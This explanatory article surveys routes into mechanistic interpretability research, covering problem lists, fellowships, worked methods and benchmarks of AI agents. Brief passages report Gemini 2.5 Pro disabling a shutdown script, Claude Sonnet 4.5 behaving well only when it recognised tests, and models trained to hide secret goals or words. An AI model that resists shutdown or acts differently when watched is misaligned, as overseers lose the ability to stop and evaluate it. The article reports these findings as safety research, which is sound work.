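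The list has 46 ideas in seven groups. Half are about sparse autoencoders and related methods.

| Group | Ideas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 23 | Do the same features appear in language models of different sizes? |
| Applied interpretability | 9 | Label every feature in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 |
| Theory | 6 | How sparse should we expect a language model's features to be? |
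| Models designed to be interpretable | 3 | Convert a trained model into a form that is easier to interpret |
| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 | What is a feature? |
| Finding features by other methods | 1 | Search directly for directions that are easy to label |
| Engineering | 1 | Write a better set of simple stories and train small models on it |

Apollo's team didn't rate the ideas by difficulty. It warned that some were vague and that not every member considered every idea a priority. Each idea is listed with the first name of the person who proposed it, and the team invited readers to get in touch. A beginner might need to, because the ideas assume very different amounts of background.

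One of the easier problems is to find out whether sparse autoencoders trained on language models learn pairs of opposite features. A feature in a sparse autoencoder can be active or inactive, but never negative. If a model represented mood along a single line, with happy text at one end and sad text at the other, the autoencoder would need two features pointing in opposite directions to cover it.

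Someone who has worked through ARENA's exercises could download a trained autoencoder and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. An ordinary laptop can handle the roughly 200 million pairs that 20,000 features produce. A commenter did this for an autoencoder trained on GPT-4 and found that only 286 of roughly 256,000 features, or about one in 900, had a partner with a similarity below −0.9. That nearly settles the question for one autoencoder, but a newcomer could still repeat the test on others and check whether the paired features have opposite meanings.

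A project in the theory group is much harder to start. The goal is to find a lower bound on the local learning coefficient, a measure from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. The coefficient is low when many different settings of a network's weights give nearly the same loss. One bound is half the number of directions in which the loss curves, which can be counted using the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives).

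Take a network with only two weights, a and b, and the loss

L = a² + b⁴

At the minimum, a = b = 0, the loss curves in the direction of a, but its second derivative in the direction of b is 12b², which is 0. The Hessian therefore has one curved direction and gives a bound of ½. The true coefficient is ½ + ¼ = ¾, because b also affects the loss, though more weakly. Apollo's team wanted to know how large the bound is in real networks, and how much it improves with the higher-order terms that the Hessian leaves out. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 15 million billion entries. A newcomer would need to understand the theory and find a way to estimate the number of curved directions without writing out the full Hessian.

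In the comments on Apollo Research's post, Nanda agreed that his own list was badly out of date. When someone suggested putting a notice on it, he replied that this seemed reasonable, that he had been putting off an updated version, and that he had nothing he was confident enough to recommend instead. He added the note that July, after this exchange.

### A map of the field's open problems

In 2025, Lee Sharkey of Apollo and 28 co-authors published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with the same title as the filtered version of Nanda's list. Apollo compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, from the views of people at AI companies, universities and non-profits. It covers the field's methods, their possible uses, and links to policy and society. It is most useful to people planning a research programme, since many of the problems are far too large for a first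 project.

One open problem is how best to divide a network into parts that researchers can study separately. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence against using the obvious parts, namely that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, that some representations may span several layers, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Sparse autoencoders divide the network differently, but no solid theory explains why their features should be the right parts.

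By contrast, problem 3.1 from 2022, rated A, is to work out how a small transformer sorts a list. The learner can treat the attention head as the right unit, because the model may have only one. They know the correct output for every list and can check an explanation against all the pairs of numbers. For the question about joints, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a good answer.

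Nanda is one of the 29 authors. In his guide, he recommends the review as a quick way to find out what exists, but warns that its contributors are opinionated and that beginners shouldn't defer to it too much.

### From the basics to a first project

Nanda's main advice in the guide is to learn the bare minimum, start doing research, and fill gaps when a project exposes them. He thinks people from academic backgrounds often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

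| Stage | Time | What the learner does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month, or about 200 hours | Writes a small transformer, learns the main techniques, skims papers | After a month, even if it feels too soon |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks, with one to five days for each project | Extends a known result or explores an odd behaviour | When the learner stops learning much from a project |
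| Sprints | One to two weeks each | Takes on more ambitious projects and writes up the good ones | After each sprint, unless the project is going very well |

Someone working full-time would start their first sprint after six to eight weeks. Nanda bases these timings on his experience supervising people, and he calls the plan one of several reasonable ways to learn.

Nanda considers four techniques essential for the first month: activation patching, linear probes, using sparse autoencoders, and reading the texts that most activate a part of the model. He says learners should be able to code each technique on GPT-2 Small, with help, and explain it to someone else, but they don't need to know how to train a sparse autoencoder. He also tells them to read at least one paper carefully from start to finish.

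The mini-projects are disposable. Nanda's suggestions include testing whether the refusal direction, reported in a paper from his stream, also works in a new model, and applying the methods of *Thought Anchors* to new kinds of prompt. He tells beginners to avoid papers that are very technical or need a lot of computing power. Each project ends with at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

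Nanda says that beginners can spend more than half of a project working out what is happening, and that this is fine as long as they keep learning, although they often think they need a plan at all times. As a rough guide, he suggests that they try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can choose another problem after two or three dead ends. Before any experiment that takes over 30 minutes, he advises them to consider whether there is a quicker way to find out the same thing.

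Once beginners have a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, then turn these into experiments. Nanda is especially suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones look exciting. Suppose a beginner gets 50 true and 50 false results, and 5 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones look exciting. Then only 20 per cent of the exciting results are true, compared with half of all the results.

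In the last stage, the default is to drop the project after each sprint. This is meant to keep people from spending months on their first ambitious idea, but a project that keeps going well can still grow into a paper.

### Making a model sound happier

One of the exercises for the first month is to make a model such as GPT-2 Small write happier text without retraining it:

1. Ask a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
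2. Run GPT-2 Small on all of them and save the residual stream at a middle layer. Average it over the happy prompts, then over the sad ones. Each average is a list of 768 numbers.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a steering vector, v = mean(happy) − mean(sad).
4. While the model continues some new prompts, change the residual stream x at the same layer to x + c × v, where c is a number the learner chooses.
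5. Ask another language model to rate how happy each continuation is. Compare the ratings with those for c = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

The subtraction removes what the two sets of prompts have in common. Suppose each average had only two numbers, (6, 3) for the happy prompts and (6, 1) for the sad ones. The first number might reflect that all the prompts are short English sentences. It cancels, leaving v = (0, 2). With c = 3, an activation of (5, 1) becomes (5, 7), so only the number that distinguishes happy from sad changes.

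Nanda warns that the first token of a prompt often has unusually large activations, so learners should leave it out of the averages. Suppose its activation is the same for every prompt and has a size of 3,000, where 50 is normal. If the happy prompts are 10 tokens long and the sad ones 12, it adds 300 to one average and 250 to the other. The difference of 50 is as large as a normal activation, but it only reflects the difference in prompt length.

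The other is the choice of c. The model's behaviour varies a lot with it, so the learner has to try several values. If c is too small, little changes, and if it is too large, the text can become incoherent. A model that repeats "happy" twenty times could still get a high rating, so the learner should read the text as well as check the ratings.

A random vector of the same length is also a good comparison. Nanda cites a published method for removing dangerous knowledge from models. Its inventors thought it depended on a meaningful direction, but later research found that the added vector was just large enough to break the model, and that a random one did equally well. He adds that a researcher who wants to persuade anyone to use steering has to show that it works better than changing the model's instructions.

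Anthropic's researchers used almost the same method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of its time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become much better at recognising them. The researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The subtracted vector might itself have contained something connected with misbehaviour. Nanda's team doubts this, but researchers using the method have to check.

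### Why research taste comes last

Nanda puts skills in order of how soon a learner finds out whether they got something right:

- Within minutes or hours: writing and debugging an experiment, and interpreting a single result.
- Within days: exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results (though learning to make them really clear to other people takes longer).
- Within weeks: choosing the next experiment, and deciding whether to abandon a project.
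- Within months: coming up with good research ideas, the core of what he calls research taste.

He recommends learning the fast skills first. In 200 hours, someone who gets feedback every two hours can learn from 100 attempts. If it takes three months to find out whether an idea was good, 200 hours isn't enough for even one attempt. The fast skills also help with learning the slow ones, because a person who runs experiments quickly and reads them correctly can test more ideas.

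Beginners still need a question to work on before they have developed research taste, so Nanda advises them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. Problem lists also let newcomers borrow an experienced researcher's judgement. But that judgement goes out of date, as Nanda's own list shows, which may be why the guide concentrates on skills.

Novices often become confident in an idea long before they can recognise a bad one. Nanda thinks they can learn from pursuing such an idea once or twice and finding out it was wrong, particularly when this takes only a few days.

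Nanda suggests exercises for later on that give learners faster feedback on their research taste. Before a meeting, a learner can write down what they expect their mentor to say about each question, then ask about any answers that surprise them. Without a mentor, they can read a paper's introduction and predict the methods and results before reading on. This trains them to agree with other researchers, who may be wrong, but it takes an hour instead of several months.

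This order is awkward for people who want to apply to Nanda's MATS stream. He looks for taste in applications, so they can't ignore it for long. They have an advantage if they already know someone with good judgement.

### What to use language models for

In 2022, a beginner who got stuck had to search tutorials or ask a person. Nanda now tells learners to use language models throughout, because he thinks the models often know more than a novice, even when they know less than an expert. He advises giving the model the relevant paper or the library's source code first.

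A typical exercise is to explain a technique, such as activation patching, in your own words and ask a model for corrections. Models tend to be too lenient, so Nanda suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation, for example a friend who wants brutally honest feedback. The model's tendency to please the user then leads it to criticize. He suggests catching invented facts by asking two models the same question, or by asking one model to find errors in another's answer.

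Nanda's advice on using AI to write code depended on the code's purpose. He said learners doing ARENA's exercises should use a model only as a tutor, in a separate browser window, and shouldn't copy its code. Once they were doing research, he thought it would be a mistake not to use an AI code editor. He was more cautious about agents that write whole programs, which he recommended for first drafts and throwaway code. If a model wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he advised rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case a bug had produced the result.

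Nanda says his MATS fellows improved noticeably over about six months, and he attributes a good part of this to better models. This is his impression, and some of the improvement may have come from his choosing new people each time. He expected this part of the guide to date quickly, and it has, because newer models have replaced the ones he named and agents can now do much more of the work.

### Fads and what to study instead

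Newcomers often find a subject through papers that are a year or two old and don't realise that the field has moved on. Nanda lists three areas that he thinks were worth exploring at first but now have less to offer:

- Small models trained on artificial tasks, such as arithmetic. Researchers now know that some of these are interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings will apply to real models.
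- Circuits made of attention heads and layers, as in the indirect object identification study. After finding one, researchers often had no obvious next step, because the parts didn't have clear meanings. He thinks a new circuit is only worth publishing if it reveals something deeper about the model.
- Incremental research on sparse autoencoders, such as small changes to their design, or papers that simply try them on another task.

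The first two cover 71 of the 339 rows in the table of Nanda's 2022 problems, including the sorting problem and the three-letter acronyms. The third was current when Apollo published its list. Some of Apollo's ideas, like finding a better way to initialise an autoencoder, would probably now count as incremental. Nanda also criticises some of his own papers.

Nanda also explains why he changed his mind about autoencoders, which his team spent most of 2024 studying. The team first tried to improve how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but he learned little from this because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. The team then compared autoencoders with simpler methods on particular tasks. He found that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about what a model was doing, but linear probes and steering vectors were better at detecting or changing a concept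 the researchers already had in mind.

Nanda therefore still recommends autoencoders as a tool for exploration. He makes exceptions for attribution graphs and for designs that fix a known fault, such as nested autoencoders that reduce absorption. He puts the warning after the mini-projects because learners don't need to discover anything new in those. For example, spending a few days working out how a tiny model sorts a list is still good practice.

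He instead recommends subjects such as models with a hidden goal. In one study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret objective and challenged several teams to find it. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team that could only study the model's behaviour came second, which is weak evidence for interpretability. Nanda's team later noted that the teams using interpretability also had access to a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so a good search tool could find much of the answer.

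For beginners, he suggests smaller open models that contain a secret word but avoid revealing it. The learner tries to extract the word using as many methods as possible. As with the sorting problem, the answer is known, so a person working alone can tell whether a method worked. But these models write ordinary text, which the sorting model does not, and the skills involved are closer to those needed to check whether a real model is hiding information.

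Another recommended topic is reasoning models. Nanda had put them first in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, his list for applicants in early 2025, noting that some had become small enough to study easily. These models write very long answers and pick each token partly at random, so a small change early on can lead to completely different reasoning. In a December 2025 post on promising research areas, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind called this area extremely neglected and admitted that it didn't know how to fully trace such a computation. A beginner may therefore find something new, but can't rely on an established method.

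The third is automated interpretability, which uses language models to do some of the research. One of Nanda's fellows took a day to build an agent that used GPT-5 to find differences between two models. Testing these agents is harder than building them. An agent that correctly explains a famous circuit may be repeating a paper from its training data, as GPT-5 did with indirect object identification, so models with newly planted secrets make a better test.

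### How the pragmatic turn affects newcomers

Nanda recommends these subjects partly because he has given up on completely reverse-engineering a model. He thinks models have some understandable structure that drives their important behaviour, along with a very long tail of small rules, which is close to what Shlegeris suspected in 2022. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability and urged others to join it. The team now checks its progress with "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a future safety problem. Nanda added links to the new posts at the top of his guide.

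For newcomers, this means trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated clearly in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This answered their question, so they stopped there. Someone who knew nothing about attention heads could have run the same experiment.

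Another is a time limit on curiosity-driven exploration. The team aims to explore for about two weeks, then look for a task that tests whether it has learned anything real. It considers open-ended exploration harder than focused research, and often suggests that people at an early stage start with a provisional task, which they can change after a few days.

Some researchers objected to the reasoning behind this. One argued that important scientific discoveries tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so asking people to justify each project by its expected effect on AI safety would steer them away from the best ones. Nanda's team had anticipated a similar objection in its post. The team accepted that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that part of the field should work this way, but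 thought that curiosity-driven research already attracted too many people.

The disagreement matters most for ambitious projects. One of Apollo's ideas is to write ordinary code for every rule researchers can find in a tiny language model, then see how close the code comes to the model's performance. It would be hard to show in two weeks that this was worth continuing. A complete beginner loses little by following the time limit, because first projects are usually badly chosen. The objection is stronger for someone deciding what to specialise in.

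Newcomers also get conflicting advice about which models to study, though those who only want to practise can ignore the dispute. In September, Nanda recommended models with artificial secrets as a good introduction. In December, his team said it would hold research on artificially constructed models to a higher standard than research on ordinary ones, because their quirks may not appear anywhere else. It put GPT-2 Small in the same category. One commenter disagreed, arguing that future systems will differ so much from today's that researchers should build models to imitate them. The team still accepts planted secrets when they test one specific thing, such as whether a method can extract hidden information.

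### Projects that come with a mentor

Some newer lists are tied to programmes. For spring 2026, SPAR, the part-time remote fellowship, listed 137 projects, each with its own mentors. For one project, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed looking for signs of deception and power-seeking in a model's activations, so that a monitor could stop the model before it acted. Other projects were unrelated to interpretability, such as one on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

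A reader can take an idea from such a list without joining, as people did with Nanda's problems. But the descriptions are short because the mentor is supposed to supply the rest, whereas in 2022 Nanda wrote pages of tips and links for people who would never meet him. SPAR applicants who are accepted by a mentor have someone who can answer their questions and notice when the project has gone out of date.

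## How the routes compare: speed, selection and reliability

The routes that give newcomers the most help also turn the most people away. Anyone can pick a problem from a public list, but nobody has to answer their questions. Nanda meets his fellows every week, but they must first pass two rounds of selection.

| Route | Length | Who picks the question | Mentor's time | Entry test | Usual output |
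|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's 200 problems | No limit | Reader, from the list | None | None | Often nothing on record, sometimes a post or paper |
| Alignment Jams | A weekend | Team, with a list of ideas to draw on | A talk beforehand, judges' comments afterwards | None | Short report |
| REMIX | A month or more | Redwood staff, by default | Staff supervision, too little according to critics | Form, programming tests, interview | Explanation of one model behaviour; at least one substantial paper |
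| ARENA | Four to five weeks | Course staff, then participants for the final project | Teaching assistants on call | Form, coding test, interview | Solved exercises and a one-week project |
| Apollo's 46 ideas | No limit | Reader, from the list | None promised, but readers may get in touch | None | No overall record |
| Nanda's MATS stream | Five weeks online, then 12 in person | Fellows, with Nanda's advice | 1.5 hours a week for each pair | Research task of 12 to 20 hours, then a two-week sprint | Conference paper |
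| Other MATS streams | 10 to 12 weeks | Mentor, fellow or both | Varies, plus a weekly meeting with a research manager | Central tests, then the mentor's choice | Research project, often a paper after an extension |

The table can't show which format teaches research best, because the formats start with different people. Someone who has passed Nanda's research task would probably do better than average at a weekend hackathon. Most of the information about outputs comes from the organisers, who have more reason to describe a project that worked than one that failed.

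### What made quick results possible

Most of the quick projects had a narrow question, ready-made tools, a small model, a deadline and someone experienced to consult. No programme has tested these factors separately, but several projects lacked one of them, which gives a rough idea of how much each matters.

People who used Nanda's 2022 list had narrow questions, TransformerLens and models that ran in a free notebook, but no deadline. By May 2025, the public spreadsheet showed finished work for only about 19 of its first 98 problems. At the November 2022 hackathon, about 70 people with much the same tools submitted 25 reports in a weekend. A deadline probably helps people finish, but it also changes what they count as finished, because a hackathon team submits whatever it has on Sunday. Someone working alone can stop with the problem half solved.

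Philip Quirke had a deadline and a narrow question about addition, but didn't know the tools well enough to run any experiments that weekend. The hackathon team that studied sorting ran experiments and could back up its answer. Sorting is an easier problem, so familiarity with the tools may not explain the whole difference.

Projects can use larger models if someone pays for the computing. *Thought Anchors* used a model with 14 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small, and the team still released the paper within a few months of starting to label its data. The team had a computing budget, and an experienced supervisor had come up with the main method.

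A narrow question is harder to replace. Ryan Greenblatt had research experience, good software and tiny models for his work on "is" and "was", but ended up with a long list of small rules. The quick results on acronyms and comparing years depended partly on choosing behaviours with a compact explanation, which was Shlegeris's "streetlight" complaint.

The importance of a mentor is less clear. REMIX's critics partly blamed a lack of mentorship for its failed projects, and its clearest success, the greater-than paper, had an experienced supervisor. But the sorting team didn't need an expert to judge its explanation, because the team could check it against the model's weights and the known right answers. A mentor probably matters most when nobody knows the answer and someone has to notice that a plausible result is wrong.

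### Time that doesn't count towards the total

Nanda's fellows write their papers in a 12-week research phase, but in the round that opened in August 2025, that phase ended 210 days after the application deadline. Many fellows then stay on to finish the paper. According to MATS's *Winter 2024* page, 72 per cent of the fellows who applied for an extension in that cohort got one.

The 12 hours allowed for the application task also exclude preparation, which Nanda's August 2025 call for applicants didn't limit. A beginner who spent the full 200 hours that his self-study guide allows for the basics would have done 94 per cent of the total 212 hours of work before starting the task.

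Some people who produced papers quickly, such as the copy-suppression team, were also not beginners. MATS staff write in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) that the program relies heavily on selecting such people, because the necessary skills usually take years to develop and the research phase lasts only ten weeks. They find it more reliable to pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

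Finally, a "result" from a hackathon can be an untested hypothesis, whereas one from Nanda's stream is usually a paper that has to pass peer review. Few of Apart's hackathon reports have led to such a paper.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS's report draws on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorts researchers into three types, while acknowledging that few people fit one exactly:

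- Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Buck Shlegeris is one of the examples.
- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. The examples include Nanda and Chris Olah.
- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it, but contribute most by managing people and projects.

Most organisations wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had long backlogs of experiments, and small organisations usually already had a founder with a strong vision, so they rarely needed another connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. MATS decided to favour iterators in its intake, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

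MATS uses timed coding tests because they favour iterators. According to the report, if two applicants get the same CodeSignal score, the one who finished sooner is the stronger iterator. That rule now looks doubtful, because MATS later found almost no correlation between fellows' coding scores and their mentors' ratings of them.

Nanda's research task also tests whether applicants choose a good question and doubt their own results, but someone who needs weeks to develop an idea will have little to show after 12 hours. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, puts even more weight on speed. He explains on MATS's page for his stream that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast.

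None of the routes is good at finding connectors. The people MATS interviewed mostly thought that identifying them takes long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One suggested interviewing every applicant who passed a first screen. Connectors take longer to produce anything useful, and MATS warns against judging them by their short-term output. Connectors who work from a problem list can take as long as they need, but they have nobody to challenge their ideas.

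The best sign of an amplifier is management experience, which a coding test doesn't measure. People with that experience are also likely to have jobs they would have to leave for a full-time fellowship, so a part-time course like TARA or a weekend hackathon is easier for them to join.

Some readers objected to the report's ranking. One compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because a field may need connectors most for organisations that don't exist yet. Someone on Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were its most important hires at the time, and that MATS had undervalued research engineers. A MATS author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so the field could be short of managers and still need many more iterators.

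MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025. Organisations still preferred iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experiments. If they are right, tests of speed select for a skill that is losing value. Interviewees also said that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Even so, some wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

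### Who can take part

Even programmes that play down credentials take many people with strong academic backgrounds. Such people made up 13 of the 33 recent fellows whose backgrounds Nanda lists, and nearly half of those who finished ARENA's eighth course.

In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS welcomes technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. It is unclear how much this helps them, because applicants in summer 2026 were marked down in the central screen if their experience was far from the streams they wanted.

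Nationality seems to be less of a barrier than having to move. MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international, and it pays for travel and visas. But the winter 2027 programme is mainly in Berkeley and London and lasts 12 weeks, which rules out many people with children or a job they can't leave. ARENA is shorter but pays no stipend. People can take part in SPAR and the hackathons from home, but they get less of a mentor's time or less time for research.

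Figures on gender are much harder to find than figures on degrees, so it is unclear whether these routes admit women at a different rate from AI research in general.

### The advantage of arriving early

People who entered the field before most of these programmes existed had an advantage that better training can't give later cohorts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people "extremely fast", in ways that aren't closely related to ability. For example, he joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over the team a few months later, when its leader stepped down. He was 26 at the time of the interview and had no PhD.

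Judging a route by what its first participants went on to do is risky. Joseph Bloom, for instance, was in Nanda's stream one winter and was supervising a LASR team the next year. The same training might not lead to a supervising job so quickly now, because the programmes have grown and many more people have similar experience.

A MATS author made a similar point in the comments on the 2024 report, quoting a line attributed to the physicist Paul Dirac about a period when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". The author thought AI safety was in such a period, with many useful experiments that no one had run yet. By late 2025, however, MATS's interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers. People who entered the field early can fill those jobs, while newcomers have to compete for supervisors' attention.

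### A patch that misleads

Newcomers rely on a few methods, so a flaw in one can affect many results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such a flaw in a more precise version of activation patching. Makelov and Lange did the research at MATS.

Ordinary patching replaces the entire activation of one part of a model, while subspace patching replaces only the component along a chosen direction. Researchers use subspace patching to find exactly where a model stores a piece of information. If patching a direction changes the answer as expected, it is natural to conclude that the model stores the information there.

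A tiny network shows why this can be wrong. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, A = x, B = 0 and C = x, and then computes

output = 2 × B + C

The output always equals the input, and only C carries it. A has no effect on the output. B could affect it, but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 3, so the internal numbers are (3, 0, 3). For an input of 5, they would be (5, 0, 5). We then patch from the second case into the first along a direction that mixes A and B equally. A differs by 2 between the cases and B by 0, so the patch adds the average, 1, to both A and B. The internal numbers become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

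The network now behaves as if the input had been 5. But the patch didn't change C, the only number that normally carries the input to the output. It used the difference in A to switch on B, which the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to keep track of which of the two names came first. An optimisation method found a direction in the neurons of layer 8 that seemed to hold this information, although the original study had found no significant role for those neurons. The researchers measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names:

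| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| All the layer 8 neurons | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the next layers of neurons or heads directly | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name. If the direction in the neurons held the information, removing an inactive part of it should have made little difference, but most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so subspace patching can find the right place, but a change in the answer isn't enough to show that it has. Makelov and colleagues admit that their tiny network is partly artificial, because describing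 its three numbers differently makes the misleading direction look like the real one. They consider such a redescription much less plausible in a transformer, where it would mean mixing the activations of separate components.

### How well do the circuits hold up?

The IOI circuit is known for keeping 87 per cent of GPT-2 Small's logit difference when researchers switch off everything else. Joseph Miller, one of the winners of the January 2023 hackathon, later co-wrote *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which found that this figure depends heavily on the details of the test.

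The original test replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages. Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections between heads at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The median score was then well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from other prompts instead of averages, or made the replacements at every position.

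Whether you average before or after dividing can also change the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. The IOI study used the first method, which also gives lower scores on its data.

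Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including the greater-than paper, and found that no two were the same. The circuits could still be right, because different tests can measure different things. For example, setting a head's output to zero also removes the general information that a name should come next, while replacing the output with an average preserves it. A circuit that only explains the choice between two names could reasonably fail the first test and pass the second. Because methods differ, a newcomer who reports 90 per cent hasn't necessarily found a better circuit than someone who reports 80.

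An average can also hide bad failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these in three circuits: IOI, greater-than and docstring, which predicts the next parameter in a Python function's description. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones. They ran the circuit on the normal prompt, filled in the rest of the model with activations from the corrupted one, and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions were from the full model's.

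| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The greater-than circuit, which came out of REMIX, did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. The IOI circuit often failed worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, possibly because they activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks differ and the docstring circuit comes from a different model. Still, a result from a month-long programme for newcomers performed at least as well as the one from the study that inspired it. But this was REMIX's clearest success, so it is little evidence about the programme's unpublished projects.

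Programs that search for circuits automatically have similar problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines EAP-IG, a widely used method that scores the connections in a model and keeps the most important. Earlier research had found that EAP-IG produced significantly different circuits when given new examples of the same task. The paper measures this by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index (the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either). Its own method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits that matched the model about as well. The paper also found that differently worded prompts for the same task activated distinct circuits, so a beginner who tests only one sentence template may explain less than they think.

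Rerunning someone's code is a more basic check, and many projects fail it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. These figures overstate how many findings were false, because a missing software package counted as a failure. In one of the more serious cases, an agent that reproduced the three-letter acronym study had calculated a main result on only some of the examples, and the figure changed from 0.66 to 0.72 when another agent repeated the work.

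The human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, checking the 25 entries from the November 2022 hackathon would have taken 55 hours, longer than the event. Weekend events can therefore produce reports much faster than a few judges can verify them.

### AI agents and starter-size problems

In 2026, several groups tested AI agents on interpretability tasks about the size of a beginner's project. The agents did much of the routine work well but were less reliable at checking their own explanations.

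*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that tried to explain the parts of six published circuits, including IOI, greater-than and acronyms. The researchers told it which parts belonged to each circuit. It could inspect attention, patch activations and write its own prompts, and it used these tools about 14 times per part. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones, though they didn't consistently match them. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, did about as well.

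Some of this success may have come from memory, since Claude could list the IOI circuit's heads and what each group does without running any experiments. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed its results with scrambled ones. Its performance fell substantially once more than 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, so memory can't explain all of its success. The agent also exposed a weak human explanation. Researchers had described one head in another model as attending to the previous token, but in a follow-up test on 150 texts, the head attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time.

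*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small artificial circuits to reduce the risk that agents answer from memory. The circuits do tasks such as counting and sorting, much like the algorithmic problems on Nanda's 2022 list. They come from models with known programs inside them, so the researchers knew what every part did. The paper leaves out the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because agents might remember it.

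For each part, the agent made observations, proposed a hypothesis and designed an experiment to test it. If the hypothesis failed, it tried again. The best model for each measure got the following results:

- It chose the right label for a part, out of five, 79 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44 per cent.
- It worked out the task of the whole circuit 83 per cent of the time.
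- Its written descriptions of individual parts scored 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually started with a reasonable hypothesis. They failed more often later, when their tests were incomplete, their code didn't run or they never resolved their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents could also work on a real language model. Claude correctly explained eight of the ten parts of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

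Another test used sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's guide recommends for exploration. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese, and asked them to find which of 131,072 features best represented it. An agent could write sentences in Portuguese and English sentences about Portuguese, then look for a feature that responded only to the sentences in Portuguese. The researchers compared the agent's choice with one made by experts.

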